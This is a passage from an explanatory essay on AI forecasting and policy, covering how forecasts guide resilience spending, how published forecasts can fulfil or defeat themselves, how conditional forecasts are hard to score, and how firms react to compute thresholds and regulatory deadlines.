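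Resilience still requires forecasts. Defences take time to build and budgets are limited, so someone must decide whether to begin with hospitals, software or DNA screening, and how soon. The expectation that AI will take decades to spread is itself a long-range prediction. The two approaches overlap a good deal, since both would include better evaluation and screening. They differ most over measures that are worthwhile only if dangerous AI is close, such as strict limits on who may train or release large models.

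### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can also change what it predicts. The chip industry turned Moore's law into a target and used it to coordinate its plans. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues expect optimistic AI forecasts to attract money and researchers in the same way, which may speed up development.

Warnings can have the opposite effect. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance if nobody acts, and that announcing a probability p prompts measures that reduce the chance to 20% − p/2. A forecaster who announces 20% brings the risk down to 10% and looks too pessimistic. The only announcement that matches the resulting risk is about 13%, but it leaves people less safe than announcing 20% would.

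Sempere notes that a forecaster can state the probability of an outcome if nobody acts, but nobody can score that forecast once people have acted. The conditional forecasts that help planners most are therefore often the hardest to check. Forecasters can partly solve this by publishing one probability for inaction and another for the policy they expect, since they can still score the second.

Forecasts about regulation can also be wrong because companies respond to the rules. Kumar and Manning point out that compute thresholds may discourage companies from releasing models above them, which would make their forecast of the number of such models too high. Legal deadlines can prompt companies to act early. Soares reports warnings from a member of the European Parliament and a campaigner that companies may rush high-risk systems onto the market before the postponed rules apply.

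Short-horizon technical forecasts are less exposed to these effects. Developers have already ordered most of the chips they will use next year, so a forecast of next year's training compute has little time to change the outcome. Investors, researchers and governments have fourteen years to react to a forecast for 2040.
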